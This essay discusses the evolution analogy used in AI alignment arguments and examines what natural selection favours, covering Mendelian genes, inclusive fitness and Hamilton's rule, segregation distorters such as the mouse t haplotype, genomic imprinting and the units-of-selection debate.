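*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 LessWrong post by peralice, argues that people who use the argument from evolution often count the wrong thing. Peralice's example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which peralice reads as saying that the "goal" of genes is to make as many instances of a certain molecule as possible. The word "gene" can mean a Mendelian gene, which is a unit of heredity, or a molecular gene, which is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working RNA molecule. Peralice argues that selection works on Mendelian genes.

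Organisms make little DNA, which is evidence that selection does not favour the number of DNA molecules. DNA accounts for a very small part of the energy many animals use to stay alive, so such an animal could keep several spare copies of its whole genome in every cell with almost no extra energy. If selection favoured the number of molecules, this would be an enormous improvement, and every species should have evolved it long ago. Instead, organisms generally make about as many copies as they need to function, and some discard copies they already have. Human red blood cells lose their nuclei and the DNA inside them, and so do neurons of a minute wasp, *Megaphragma mymaripenne*.

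The formula for the wolves shows why spare copies of genes are useless, since it includes the number of offspring that each kind of wolf leaves but not the contents of its muscles. A wolf with ten genomes in every muscle cell still puts one copy of each gene into each sperm, so its pups inherit no more from it than they would from any other father. The pups might also inherit a tendency to make spare copies. That tendency would spread if wolves with it left more pups, but there is no reason to expect extra DNA in their muscles to have that effect.

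A commenter under the post agrees that selection does not generally favour an organism that sprays its DNA everywhere, but notes an exception for environments where stray DNA helps to make more of the organism. For example, a pine tree releases enormous amounts of pollen, and almost all of it is wasted, but some leads to new pines.

Peralice admits other exceptions, among them viruses and transposable elements (the transposons of Cannell's example). Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that cells copy or move to new places in the same genome, and extra copies can help them spread. If a wolf has such an element at one place on one chromosome, a pup has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If the wolf also has copies on nine other chromosomes, the chance that the pup inherits at least one is 99.9%. The element can therefore spread even if it does the wolf no good. The extra copies help because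 they are in the cells that make eggs and sperm, whereas even ten copies in a muscle cell would not be passed on to pups.

So the criterion concerns variants that offspring inherit, and DNA matters because it carries those variants. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may want to pass on some of their traits, but doubt that people care about "genes, specifically". Peralice responds that passing on one's traits to the next generation is exactly what propagating one's genes means.

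That goes a little too far. A tall man who uses a tall sperm donor may get the tall son he wanted, but the son does not inherit the man's alleles. A father can also pass on a trait, such as a language or a trade, by teaching it. A trait counts towards the success of a person's genes only if the child inherits it genetically from that person. Peralice is still right that caring about inherited resemblance is much closer to the selection criterion than caring about a molecule would be. This affects what one should conclude if parents would accept a child without DNA.

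### Whether the copies must be DNA

Every human so far has inherited genes as DNA, so nobody has yet had to decide whether an inherited variant in some other form would count. A commenter under Cannell's essay used this to argue that the criterion is not fully settled. One possible training process rewards genes for the number of future copies of them in physical DNA molecules. A second also counts DNA molecules in accurate computer simulations. A third counts copies in anything that works as DNA does, whatever its chemistry. All three would have produced the same history of life up to now, as would endlessly many others.

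One of these training processes could give a very high score to a future that another would score at zero. In such a future, people might have replaced DNA with XNA, a family of synthetic molecules that can also store genetic information, or uploaded themselves, running copies of their minds on computers. The commenter remarks that a single experiment, the evolution of humans, is therefore evidence about infinitely many learning algorithms.

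The maze agent of Hubinger and colleagues had a similar ambiguity, but in what it would learn rather than in what it was rewarded for. Every door in training was red, so training did not determine whether the agent would learn to seek doors or red things. The programmers' reward did determine which of the two was correct, and anyone could look up how it would score a blue door. Evolution has no written reward to look up, only a history of which variants spread and which didn't, and that history includes no uploads.

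Cannell thought it obvious that the information in DNA matters, not the medium. Computers might one day store that information more compactly and run vast numbers of simulated ancestors, and on this view human genes would then be more successful than ever. Cannell also pointed out that none of these futures has happened, so none is evidence that evolution failed. That is correct about the past record, but it doesn't settle which criterion of success that record supports.

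Counting information is also open to a version of peralice's objection, since human genetic data can multiply without human genes reproducing. Suppose somebody stores a billion copies of a person's genome on hard disks and never uses them. No new individual inherits those copies, just as none inherits the spare DNA in a muscle cell. If simulated people had simulated children who inherited their parents' variants, the comparison with natural selection would be much closer, and one could again ask which variants were gaining share.

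Another commenter warned Cannell that if "DNA" is defined loosely enough, almost any future will count as a success for evolution. The commenter thought a future that suited evolution would be full of things trying to make as many copies of themselves as possible, whether in DNA or in software. A future of simulated humans who spent their time on play, sex and adventure would not qualify, however many there were.

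Dawkins's definition of a replicator does not mention DNA, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to count replicators in other media. But Dawkins chose to make the definition that general, and the history of life would have been the same if he had not. The commenter who listed the training processes did not think that Cannell could settle the matter by asking which of them was "reasonable". On this view, an argument about which process most resembles the way people will build AI would help.

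## The organism as the unit that selection favours

An older description of natural selection starts from organisms and their offspring. Gardner and West (2014), in *Inclusive fitness*, credit Darwin with the idea that the inherited variations that build up in a population are those associated with greater individual reproductive success. This success is measured as personal reproduction, the number of offspring an organism itself has.

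Sterile insects are hard to explain if selection favours only personal reproduction, because an inherited tendency to become a sterile worker should then have vanished long ago. In some termites, a mature colony has more than a million workers, which look after the queen and have no offspring of their own. West and Gardner's *Altruism, spite, and greenbeards* treats sterile workers as the extreme case of altruism, which in biology means behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproduction and raises another's. In milder cases, young adults of some cooperatively breeding species delay having offspring and help raise their relatives' young.

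In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how helping relatives could evolve. An allele that makes its carrier help a relative may leave the carrier with fewer offspring, but the relative may carry the same allele.

### Hamilton's rule

*Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) uses a simple model. Each organism has one parent and inherits that parent's type, helper or non-helper. Organisms meet in pairs. If neither helped, each would leave one offspring on average. A helper leaves c fewer offspring, and its partner leaves b more.

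Let P be the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, and Q the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper. The average numbers of offspring are then

helpers: 1 − c + bP

non-helpers: 1 + bQ

Helpers do better by b(P − Q) − c. The difference P − Q is the relatedness, r, which measures how much likelier a helper is than a non-helper to have a helper for a partner. So helping spreads if and only if

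rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule. Suppose that c is 0.2, b is 0.5, r is ½ and helpers make up 10% of the population. Helpers are then paired with other helpers 55% of the time, while non-helpers are paired with helpers only 5% of the time. Helpers leave 1.075 offspring on average and non-helpers 1.025, so the helpers' share rises to about 10.4%. If organisms paired up at random, r would be zero, and helpers would leave c (0.2) fewer offspring on average than non-helpers.

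Birch and Okasha (2015) point out that anything that brings helpers together can make r positive, but Hamilton at first defined r by shared ancestry. A woman who carries a rare allele got it from her mother or her father, and that parent had an even chance of passing it to her full sister too. Full siblings therefore have a relatedness of ½, half-siblings ¼ and cousins ⅛.

### What inclusive fitness leaves out

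Hamilton also wanted a quantity that belonged to the organism doing the helping. He called it inclusive fitness and defined it in two steps. Start with the number of adult offspring that an organism has, and take away whatever is due to harm or help from its neighbours. Then add the effects that the organism itself has on its neighbours' offspring numbers, each multiplied by relatedness. In symbols,

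inclusive fitness = baseline − c + Σrb

where the baseline is what the organism would have had without the social behaviour in question, c is what its own behaviour costs it, and Σrb adds up the weighted benefits to everyone it affects. Harm to a relative counts as a negative benefit.

The subtraction prevents double counting, but it is easy to forget because leaving out some of an organism's own offspring seems odd. Suppose an allele makes women give up two children each to help their full siblings have three more between them. Since rb is 1.5 and c is 2, the allele should become rarer. But a carrier's siblings often carry it too, and their help gives her 1.5 extra children on average. Those children belong in her siblings' inclusive fitness. If she gets credit for them and also for half of the three that she helped her siblings to have, the sum is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2, or +1, and the allele wrongly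 appears to spread. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) show that, in general, this mistake changes the condition for helping siblings from b/2 > c to b > c.

### Two children, or five nieces and nephews

Suppose a woman can either have two children or have none and spend her time and money helping her full sister. With her help, the sister will have five more children than she otherwise would. All the children will have the same prospects.

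| Measure | Two children of her own | Five extra nieces and nephews |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reproduction | 2 | 0 |
| Expected copies of a rare allele she carries | 2 × ½ = 1.0 | 5 × ¼ = 1.25 |
| Inclusive fitness, apart from a shared baseline | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 × ½ = 2.5 |

Helping fails completely as personal reproduction, but it is the better choice by the other two measures. Each child of hers has a ½ chance of inheriting the allele. A niece has a ¼ chance, because the sister must have the allele (½) and pass it on (½). Inclusive fitness counts one child of her own as 1, so its figures are exactly twice as large.

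The comparison is the same for a common allele. Nieces and nephews might also get a common allele from their father, but so might any child in the population. Relatedness measures only the extra chance of carrying the allele, compared with a child picked at random, and that extra chance is still twice as large for her own children as for her sister's.

Only the extra children count. If the sister would have had two of the five anyway, helping adds three, which are worth 1.5 of the woman's own, so she does better by having two herself. With four extra children, the two choices are equal. Five extra children of a half-sister would be worth 1.25.

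Helping is also riskier for any single allele. The chance that none of the five nieces and nephews inherits it is 52%, mainly because the sister may not have it, compared with 25% for the helper's own two children. But fitness is an average over many carriers, and on average the nieces and nephews carry more copies.

### Organisms as maximisers

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which an allele spreads. Hamilton also concluded that evolution should lead organisms to behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Paternotte (2020) calls this probably the most widely believed claim about maximisation in evolutionary theory. The claim does not require organisms to have inclusive fitness in mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay excerpted in Farnam Street's *The False Allure of Group Selection*, warns against concluding that people love their relatives out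 of an unconscious desire to perpetuate their genes.

The biologist Alan Grafen tried to give the claim a mathematical basis in his formal Darwinism project. He looked for exact links between changes in gene frequency and the choices of an imaginary agent that picks whichever available behaviour gives it the most inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens built a simpler version with game theory. They treated the helping model as a game between two rational players and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. If the players care only about their own offspring, neither ever helps, so assuming that organisms maximise personal reproduction leads to the wrong prediction whenever selection favours helping. If each player cares about its own offspring plus r times its partner's, both help when rb > c, which is the same condition under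 which selection favours helping.

Treating the organism as the unit is practical for biologists in the field. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, note that someone can work out how much food a cub should leave for its sibling without knowing which genes are involved. They need to know only how the behaviour affects each animal's number of offspring and how closely the animals are related. Citing a 2013 paper by West and Gardner among others, Levin and Grafen explain that treating the whole organism as a single agent usually works because selection tends to push the different genes in a genome in the same direction. The rest of the genome tends to silence the few that selection pushes another way.

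### Objections to the maximising organism

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, object that Hamilton's definition works only if effects on fitness are additive. To calculate inclusive fitness, one must divide every organism's offspring among those responsible for them. A queen may need several groups of specialised workers at once, and if she would raise no offspring with any one group missing, there is no obvious way to divide them up. Experiments on cooperating microbes have also found non-additive effects.

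Defenders of the theory answered that linear regression can always find the values of b and c that best fit the fitnesses of all the organisms in a population, and that Hamilton's rule is always true with those values. Allen and colleagues reply that this only redescribes a change that is already known, and can misdescribe its cause. They imagine a jealous animal that seeks out successful neighbours and attacks them. An attack cuts the victim's offspring from five to four and the attacker's from one to none. Because the victims still do better than average, having a jealous partner is associated with high fitness in the regression, and the attacks are classed as costly cooperation.

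Allen and colleagues conclude that evolution does not in general maximise inclusive fitness "or any other quantity". They would ask which mutations selection favours, and they treat the allele, or the set of genes, that affects behaviour as the target of selection.

Okasha and Martens reach a narrower conclusion by adding one term to their model. When two helpers meet, each gets d on top of the usual b − c, where d can be negative if two helpers interfere with each other. With b still at 0.5, c at 0.2 and r at ½, and with d at −0.08, helpers spread only until they make up 25% of the population, when both types leave 1.0625 offspring on average. But players who care about their own offspring plus r times their partner's would each help 42% of the time. So organisms at the evolutionary equilibrium do not behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, at least as Okasha and Martens define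 it.

They do behave as if they were maximising something else, which Okasha and Martens call the Grafen 1979 payoff. This is a weighted average of the number of offspring a player would have if its partner made the same choice, with weight r, and the number it would have given the partner's actual choice, with weight 1 − r. In the example, this gives the correct 25%.

### The replies, and what survives

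Levin and Grafen answer that "own offspring plus r times the partner's" is not Hamilton's quantity, because it includes the partner's help and so counts some effects twice. They say the Grafen 1979 payoff is just average offspring number, and that it makes a poor goal for behaviour because it depends on the genes of an organism's partners, which the organism cannot change. This is a reasonable objection to calling the payoff a goal, but it does not make inclusive fitness predict 25%.

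Birch (2017) gives a better reply in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, and grants that the critics are right about additivity. In Birch's example, an animal that gives alarm calls reveals where it is, so it may benefit less from other animals' calls, and the effects of calling do not simply add. But suppose a mutation raises the chance of calling by a tiny amount, δ. The effects on the caller and its neighbours are proportional to δ. The interaction arises only when both the animal and its neighbour call because of the mutation, so it is proportional to δ². If δ is 0.01, δ² is 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore.

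This changes the result of the helping model. The figure of 25% assumes that organisms always help or never do. If every organism instead helps with probability z, and mutations change z slightly, a small increase in helping changes the organism's own number of offspring at a rate of −c + dz and its partner's at a rate of b + dz. Weighting the partner's rate by r and adding the two rates gives 0.05 − 0.12z with the numbers above. Selection raises z when this sum is positive and lowers it when the sum is negative, so z settles at about 42%, the same figure that inclusive fitness predicted.

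The two results differ because a relative who shares an allele for always helping is certain to help too, and so to interfere. Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, call this the mirror effect. They argue that where it lowers an organism's success at passing on its genes, selection will favour other genes that make the behaviour a little less automatic. If so, the better long-run prediction is 42%.

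Birch concludes that inclusive fitness can still serve as a criterion for improvement. A complex behaviour may evolve through many small changes, some of which help the animal itself while others help its relatives at its own expense. Selection favours both kinds of change, but the second kind would look like a step backwards if improvement were measured by personal reproduction rather than inclusive fitness. Animals may still not reach the best possible behaviour, because environments change and the necessary mutations may never occur. Birch regards inclusive fitness maximisation as a conjecture to be tested population by population.

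The defence therefore depends on adaptations being built mostly from small changes. Hamilton thought they were, following Fisher, who compared a mutation to a random turn of the focusing knob on a microscope. A very small turn has an even chance of sharpening the image, while a large one will probably overshoot. The geneticist H. Allen Orr later found, as Birch also describes, that the early steps towards an adaptation are typically much larger than Fisher supposed and that the later ones get smaller. Inclusive fitness should thus be a better guide to how a behaviour is fine-tuned than to how it originated.

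### Recent work on the rule and the definition

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that rb > c is one of a family of rules. It fits cases where the effects of helping are independent of each other. When two helpers interfere with each other, the appropriate rule has a second benefit and a second relatedness:

rb + r′d > c

where r′ = r + (1 − r)p and p is the share of helpers. With the numbers above, this holds only while p is below 25%, which is where the helpers stopped spreading.

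One can still make the simpler rule fit such a case by recalculating b and c each generation, and it will then give the right direction of change. But van Veelen points out that a rule that leaves out social effects will too, if its single coefficient is recalculated in the same way. The fact that rb > c can always be made true is therefore no reason to prefer it. In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen says that both sides of the debate were partly right.

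Fromhage and Jennions also dispute Hamilton's definition, which they think leaves out too much. In later work with other colleagues, they argued that a termite queen, who could raise no offspring without her workers, would have an inclusive fitness of zero under his definition. They propose to count all of an organism's own offspring, plus its effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. They call this the folk definition because people often mistake it for Hamilton's. To avoid double counting when assessing a behaviour, they compare what happened with what would have happened if that one organism had behaved differently.

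Wild and West replied in November 2026 that Hamilton's subtraction removes only the ways in which an organism's social surroundings differ from the population average. All queens of the species have workers, so the workers' ordinary help is still counted. If a queen with f offspring swapped roles with a worker, they argue, she would lose f offspring and gain rf through the worker's offspring, which is a net loss whenever r is below 1. They add that the comparison proposed by Fromhage and Jennions removes the double counting only by leading back to Hamilton's answer.

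Wild and West make a good case that biologists can keep Hamilton's definition, but which definition they use makes little difference when ranking one organism's choices. The woman with the sister gets 2 for one choice and 2.5 for the other under either definition, because both are based on what happens when she alone acts differently.

### Two uses of "IGF"

Hamilton's inclusive fitness is a property of an organism. Birch stresses that Hamilton meant the individual and the effects it causes, although some biologists apply the term to a trait or a lineage. Writers on AI who say "inclusive genetic fitness" sometimes mean the organism's inclusive fitness and sometimes the spread of genes. A commenter under the 2023 dialogue between Cannell and TekhneMakre objected that the phrase confuses the inclusive fitness of humans with the allele frequencies of genes. Cannell answered that he had taken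 "IGF" from Soares and understood it as inclusive fitness. But in the same reply he measured humanity's alignment by the success of the whole species' set of genes, which is not an organism's inclusive fitness.

The commenter was right about the confusion but mistakenly described inclusive fitness as a model from before biologists knew about genes. Hamilton devised it in 1964 to work out which genes would spread.

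The two uses rank an organism's possible actions in the same order under four conditions. Each of its alleles must have an even chance of getting into each child, which rules out segregation distorters. Relatives must share genes through common ancestry, so that one value of r holds across the genome. The effects of actions must be additive, or the actions must differ only slightly. The children must have equal prospects, or the sums must give more weight to children with better prospects. Under these conditions, the expected number of copies of a rare allele that an organism passes on, directly or through relatives, is half the organism's inclusive fitness, leaving aside the baseline. An action that raises one therefore raises the other. In the example, 1.0 and 1.25 copies correspond to inclusive fitnesses of 2 and 2.5.

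Even then, a person's inclusive fitness does not show whether her genes are spreading, because an allele may have a million other carriers, and its relative frequency depends on how all of them do compared with people who don't carry it. A woman who has two children when she could instead have helped her siblings have five more has chosen the lower inclusive fitness, but an allele she carries may still be spreading.

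## When a gene gains and its organism loses, and whether there is one right unit

An organism's inclusive fitness and the spread of its genes go together only if inheritance is fair. Under Mendel's law of segregation, a person with two different alleles at some place in the genome normally puts each of them into half of their gametes (eggs or sperm).

If she has n children, each of her alleles reaches n/2 of them on average. As long as this one-half share is fixed, an allele can reach more of her children only by increasing n, which helps her other alleles just as much. Selection keeps or discards alleles separately, but because inheritance is fair, the alleles it keeps are mostly good for the whole organism.

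A segregation distorter is an allele that gets into more than half of its carrier's gametes. Suppose one gets into 90% of them but cuts the carrier's children from ten to six. The distorter reaches 5.4 children on average, compared with five for an ordinary allele in a carrier with ten children. The carrier's alleles on other chromosomes reach three children instead of five. The distorter spreads even though it harms the organism and nearly everything else in the genome.

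### A distorter that kills

A distorter can spread even if it is deadly. Suppose that one reaches 90% of the gametes of anyone with a single copy, male or female, and that every embryo with two copies dies. Let p be the distorter's share of all the eggs and sperm in one generation. If mating is random, p² of the embryos have two copies, 2p(1 − p) have one and (1 − p)² have none. The survivors are 1 − p² of the embryos, so the fraction of survivors with one copy is

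2p(1 − p) / (1 − p²) = 2p / (1 + p)

These carriers put the distorter into 90% of their gametes, and the other survivors have no copies to pass on. In the next generation, the distorter's share of the eggs and sperm is therefore

p′ = 0.9 × 2p / (1 + p) = 1.8p / (1 + p)

Under fair inheritance, the 0.9 would be 0.5, and p′ would be p / (1 + p). This is always less than p, so an ordinary allele that killed embryos in this way would become rarer every generation. The distorter does the opposite:

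| Generation | Distorter's share of eggs and sperm | Embryos that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 15% | 98% |
| 10 | 66% | 57% |
| 15 | 79% | 37% |
| Long run | 80% | 36% |

While the distorter is rare, embryos almost never inherit two copies, and its share grows by almost 80% per generation. It stops growing when p′ = p, which requires 1 + p = 1.8, so p = 0.8. By then 64% of embryos die from inheriting two copies, compared with none before the distorter appeared, and about 89% of the survivors are carriers. This is a great success if evolution is judged by the allele's relative frequency, but a disaster if it is judged by how well organisms survive and reproduce.

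### The t haplotype in mice

House mice have a distorter much like this one. The t haplotype is a block of genes that fills about a third of chromosome 17. Parts of the block are reversed relative to the ordinary chromosome, which stops the two from swapping pieces, so mice inherit the block whole. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, explain that a male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. A poison then impairs the swimming of the sperm without it, while an antidote protects the sperm that carry it. In the wild population they studied, such males passed the t haplotype to 90% of their offspring. Females with one copy pass it to about half of theirs, and embryos with two copies of the same variant usually die.

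These figures imply that when two carriers mate, 45% of their embryos should have two copies (0.9 × 0.5). *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found a loss of about that size. Carriers had litters of seven pups with ordinary mice but only four with other carriers.

Standard theory predicts that the t haplotype will have a frequency of 33% in adult mice, which would make two-thirds of them carriers. This is lower than the 80% above because only male carriers pass the haplotype to more than half of their offspring, and because the frequency is measured in adults, after embryos with two copies have died. But surveys of wild mice find only 5% to 15%.

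Manser and colleagues looked for the reason by sampling 2,177 pups in a barn near Zurich over five and a half years. The t haplotype became rarer, even though female carriers lived longer than other females. They think this is probably because females often mate with more than one male. The poison helps t sperm against the other sperm of the same male, but it also leaves him with fewer working sperm, and those seem to do badly against another male's. In an earlier experiment with mixed sperm, which covered just eight litters, carriers fathered only 22% of the pups. Simulations that included multiple mating could reproduce the decline. If this is right, the t haplotype's frequency depends on both its advantage within each male and its disadvantage when males compete.

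### Transposable elements and imprinted genes

Transposable elements, which cells copy or move to new places in the genome, make up over 46% of human DNA, according to *Transposable elements as genome regulators in normal and malignant haematopoiesis*. Ågren and Clark (2018) recount in *Selfish genetic elements* how two papers in *Nature* made biologists take such DNA seriously in 1980. Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick argued in one, and Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza in the other, that much of the DNA in genomes like ours could have persisted because it gets itself copied, without being useful to the organism.

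But most of the 46% is left over from old copying. *Emerging Functions of the Repeat Genome in Nuclear Structure* reports that the human genome contains about 560,000 sequences from the L1 family, of which only 80 to 100 can still copy themselves. New insertions sometimes break an important gene, and Ågren and Clark mention links to cancer and haemophilia. They add that most random insertions seem fairly harmless and that a few are useful.

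Imprinted genes can produce conflict even when both parents' copies of a gene have an equal chance of being passed on. Cells normally use both copies of a gene or neither, but at the small group of imprinted genes, a chemical mark made in the egg or sperm switches off the copy from one parent.

The biologist David Haig's explanation, the kinship theory, starts from the fact that a mother's children may have different fathers. Suppose a fetus can take extra food from its mother, which raises its own expected number of offspring by 0.3 but lowers that of a later half-sibling, who has a different father, by 0.8. An allele that the fetus got from its mother has a ½ chance of being in the half-sibling, so by Hamilton's rule it gains 0.3 and loses 0.4. An allele from the father has no chance of being in the half-sibling, so it loses nothing. Selection therefore favours taking the food if the copy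 from the father controls the behaviour, and not taking it if the copy from the mother does.

The usual relatedness of ¼ between half-siblings is the average of ½ and 0. With that average, the fetus gains 0.3 and loses 0.2, so taking the food raises its inclusive fitness. The sum is correct for the organism, but averaging obscures that half of its alleles would do better if it left the food alone.

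Experiments on mice fit the kinship theory well. A mouse fetus normally uses only its father's copy of *Igf2* and only its mother's copy of *Igf2r*. Deleting the father's *Igf2* stunts the fetus, while deleting the mother's *Igf2r* makes it grow too large, according to *Cellular Functions of Genetically Imprinted Genes in Human and Mouse*. The theory has rivals, including the idea that imprinting selects whichever copy works better with the organism's other genes, but *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* describes the kinship theory as the most widely accepted and best supported. Austin Burt and Robert Trivers covered imprinting, distorters and transposable elements together in *Genes in Conflict* (2006), the first book on the whole subject.

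### How much conflict there is in humans

In the best test for distorters in people, Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022, *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*) analysed 41,189 sperm from 25 men. The sequencing read only about 1% of each sperm's DNA, so they worked out the rest by comparing each sperm with others from the same man. Then, at each place where a man had two different alleles, they tested whether one was in significantly more than half of his sperm.

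They found no such allele. The largest imbalance, near the end of chromosome 2 in one man, was 56.2%, which chance could produce over so many tests. Two sperm from the same man shared 49.9996% of these alleles on average, almost exactly the expected half. With a typical donor's 1,711 sperm, the test had a 91% chance of detecting an allele that reached 58%. So it would very probably have detected any distorter carried by 90% of a donor's sperm, at least in the parts of the genome it covered.

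This evidence has gaps. Carioscia and colleagues could not study eggs, where distortion may be easier because only one of the cells that the division produces becomes the egg. They also had to leave out highly repetitive DNA, and a sample of 25 men will miss most rare alleles. More seriously, their test would probably not have found a human version of the t haplotype, because it counted all the sperm, whether or not they swam well, and so would have found 50% of each kind.

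Studies of families can detect that sort of distortion, but human families are small. In *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) got around this by using only the recorded sex of 76,445 people in a Utah database that goes back to the 1700s. One line of fathers and sons produced 60 sons and 29 daughters over seven generations, as expected if its Y chromosome were getting into about two-thirds of the children. After correction for the number of lines tested, the probability of such a result by chance was about 2.5%. That is suggestive, but it's a single family picked out because it was extreme, and nobody has examined the men's sperm. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues say that no one has yet definitively identified a distorter in humans.

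The evidence for imprinting is better. Hofmeister, Cavinato and colleagues (2025), in *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals*, worked out which parent each allele came from in 109,385 British people. They found more than 30 cases in which an allele's effect depended on which parent it came from, and in over a third of these the maternal and paternal copies had opposite effects. One allele raises the odds of type 2 diabetes by 14% if it comes from the father and lowers them by 9% if it comes from the mother. All the opposite effects were on growth or metabolism, as expected under the kinship theory.

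Hofmeister and colleagues take this as support for the theory, but they also suggest that some of the opposite effects may arise less directly, from a single variant that alters two neighbouring genes, one active only on the father's chromosome and the other only on the mother's. For most traits, the difference between maternal and paternal effects explains much less of the variation between people than ordinary genetic effects do. Imprinting thus seems to reflect a real conflict in humans, but one that involves a small part of the genome and mainly affects growth and metabolism.

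Pregnancy also involves a conflict between two organisms. Furness (2025), in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, found that single babies born in the United States in 2022 weighed 3,272 grams on average, but that deaths were fewest among those weighing 3,500 to 3,700 grams. One possible reason is that the best weight for the baby is higher than the best weight for a mother who may have more children. Each organism's inclusive fitness favours something different, so the conflict would exist even if all the genes within each organism gained and lost together.

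### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why organisms work as well as they do despite distorters. A distorter harms most of the thousands of other genes in its carrier. A mutation in any of these genes can spread if it switches the distorter off, so sooner or later one probably will. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority defeats a small "cabal". Genes don't vote or plan, but the argument depends only on there being many more places in the genome that can mutate to suppress the distorter than places that can gain from it.

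Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this into a mathematical model. Their distorter changes some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, and gets into more gametes as a result. The change costs the organism a fraction c_trait of its offspring, and a suppressor costs it a fraction c_sup. The suppressor spreads if

c_sup < c_trait

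If suppressing a distorter reduces an organism's offspring by 1%, a distorter that reduces them by 0.5% can persist, but a suppressor of one that reduces them by 20% will spread. Distorters also tend to evolve stronger effects, because up to a point these get them into more gametes. Many therefore become harmful enough for suppressors to spread.

The right mutation takes time to occur, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over long periods. Let θ be the fraction of the genome that gains from a given distortion. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion is about θ / (1 − θ) of its full strength. Scott and West estimate that about 4% of a woman's genes, those on the X chromosomes and outside the nucleus, would gain from a bias towards daughters. Such a distorter would therefore achieve about 4% of its full effect on average.

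Flies provide some evidence for this. In most species with an X chromosome that distorts the sex ratio, biologists have found suppressors on other chromosomes. Crosses between species sometimes produce a very uneven sex ratio, because the young inherit a distorter without the suppressor that had been hiding its effect.

Scott and West's model covers only distorters that gain by changing a trait. It leaves out transposable elements and distorters that simply destroy or disable rival sperm, like the t haplotype. Leigh's reasoning can still apply to these. Suppose the deadly distorter above makes up 80% of gametes. A carrier loses 72% of its embryos (0.9 × 0.8), but with a suppressor that restores fair inheritance it would lose 40%. Out of 100 embryos, 60 would survive instead of 28, and half of the survivors would inherit the suppressor.

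Yet Manser and colleagues report that suppressors of the t haplotype seem to be rare in wild mice, even though the haplotype is between 1.5 and 2 million years old. One reason may be that the haplotype is too uncommon to do much damage. When its relative frequency is 10%, a male carrier loses 9% of his embryos and would still lose 5% with a suppressor. *Ancient gene drives* describes other distorters that have persisted without taking over, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. The parliament of genes explains well why organisms generally look designed for their own reproduction, but it doesn't guarantee that they always are.

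### The charge of bookkeeping

Many biologists and philosophers accept these facts but still disagree about whether selection acts on genes. In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that one can always describe selection by giving each allele a fitness, but that this description often records only which alleles became more common, without identifying the cause.

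Their main example was sickle-cell disease. People with two sickle-cell alleles, S, have severe anaemia. People with one S and one ordinary allele, A, are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria. People with two A alleles have no anaemia and no protection. Suppose that where malaria is common these three kinds of people have fitnesses of 0.2, 1 and 0.9. The fitness of each allele is then the average over the people its copies are in:

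| Relative frequency of S | Fitness of S | Fitness of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 11% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.93 |

S spreads while it is rare, because nearly all its copies are in people who have just one. It declines when it is common, because more of its copies are in people with two. Sober and Lewontin concluded that S has no constant effect for selection to favour or oppose. It helps next to A and harms next to another S, so the cause is the pair of alleles a person has. In the middle row, where S is at 11%, the two alleles have the same fitness and their frequencies stop changing. Selection continues, because people still die of malaria and anaemia in every generation, but the allele fitnesses alone don't show it.

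Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) that the other allele is part of S's environment, just as malaria is. S has one effect next to A and another next to another S, and there is nothing mysterious about a cause whose effect depends on its surroundings. Averaging can't be the problem either, because the fitness of a person with one S is itself an average over places with more malaria and places with less.

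Sterelny and Kitcher drew the pluralist conclusion that the same process can have several equally good descriptions, in terms of genes or of organisms, and that there is no further fact about which is the real unit of selection. They thought the description in terms of genes had the advantage of always being available. When a distorter spreads at the expense of its carriers, a description that mentions only the fitness of organisms leaves out why it spreads.

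Pluralists are right that the allele fitnesses in the table are not mistakes, but calculating them requires knowing which alleles share a body and how well each kind of body does. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd made this objection to pluralism in 2005, arguing that gene-level models get their causal information from models of organisms. Her objection counts against treating the two descriptions as equally informative about sickle-cell disease, though it doesn't show that the organism is always the right unit.

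### Separating the process from the point of view

In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Samir Okasha distinguishes two ideas that are both called gene selection. One is a perspective from which any evolution by natural selection can be seen as competition between alleles. The other is a process in which some genes leave more copies than others in the same organism. The perspective applies to both sickle-cell disease and distorters, but only distorters involve the process.

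The Price equation makes it possible to measure the difference. Its selection term covers differences between organisms, and its transmission term covers differences between an organism and what it passes on. For the deadly distorter, let z be the fraction of an embryo's two copies that are distorters, and count from one generation's gametes to the next. The change in the distorter's share is

Δp = −p² / (1 + p) + 0.8p / (1 + p)

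The first term is negative because embryos with two copies of the distorter die. The second is positive because the distorter makes up half of a carrier's own copies of the gene but is in 90% of its gametes. When p is 50%, selection between organisms reduces the distorter's share by about 17 percentage points, and unfair inheritance adds about 27. At 80% the two terms are −36 and +36, so the distorter's share stops rising there.

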